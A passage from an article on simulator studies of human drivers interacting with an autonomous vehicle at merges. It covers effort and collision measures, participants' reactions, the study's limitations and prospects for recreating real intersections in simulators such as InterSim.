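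| Effort | How much attention and work the encounter takes | Time spent looking at the other vehicle | Participants looked longer |
| Ability | How well the AV handles the encounter | Collisions and who merged in front | Collisions in 3% of trials instead of 1%, not a significant difference; only a slight difference in who merged in front |

The rows above the last one show problems with the AV that a count of who went first would miss. From the last row alone, the AV would have seemed about as good as a human driver. One participant said the green car, an AV, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Of the 13 who noticed a difference, five said they responded by taking the initiative and seven by being more careful. The same confusing behaviour could therefore make one driver speed up and another hang back.

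The evidence for greater effort is weaker. The simulator had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see the other car, and they found the headset tiring. They may also have spent longer looking at the AV because merging with it took longer. The questionnaire asked specifically about colours, which may have prompted some people to remember differences. Scarì and colleagues had adjusted the planner for their simulator, and those changes could have caused some of its faults.

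The framework could make comparisons between simulator and road more informative, though it doesn't make the simulator more realistic. For example, drivers might go first equally often in both places but feel much less safe in front of a real AV. Researchers could check this by using the same AV software and measures on a test track and in a simulated copy of it, as Boda and colleagues did with the cyclist.

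Real intersections are becoming easier to copy in simulators. *InterSim* (2026) describes a simulator that recreates specific intersections from road agencies' designs and traffic data, and lets either a person or automated driving software control the same car under identical conditions. Its first two studies examine the safety of an unusual road layout and driving that saves fuel. But if researchers recreated an intersection that robotaxis already use, they could compare drivers' choices in the simulator with recordings from the real one.
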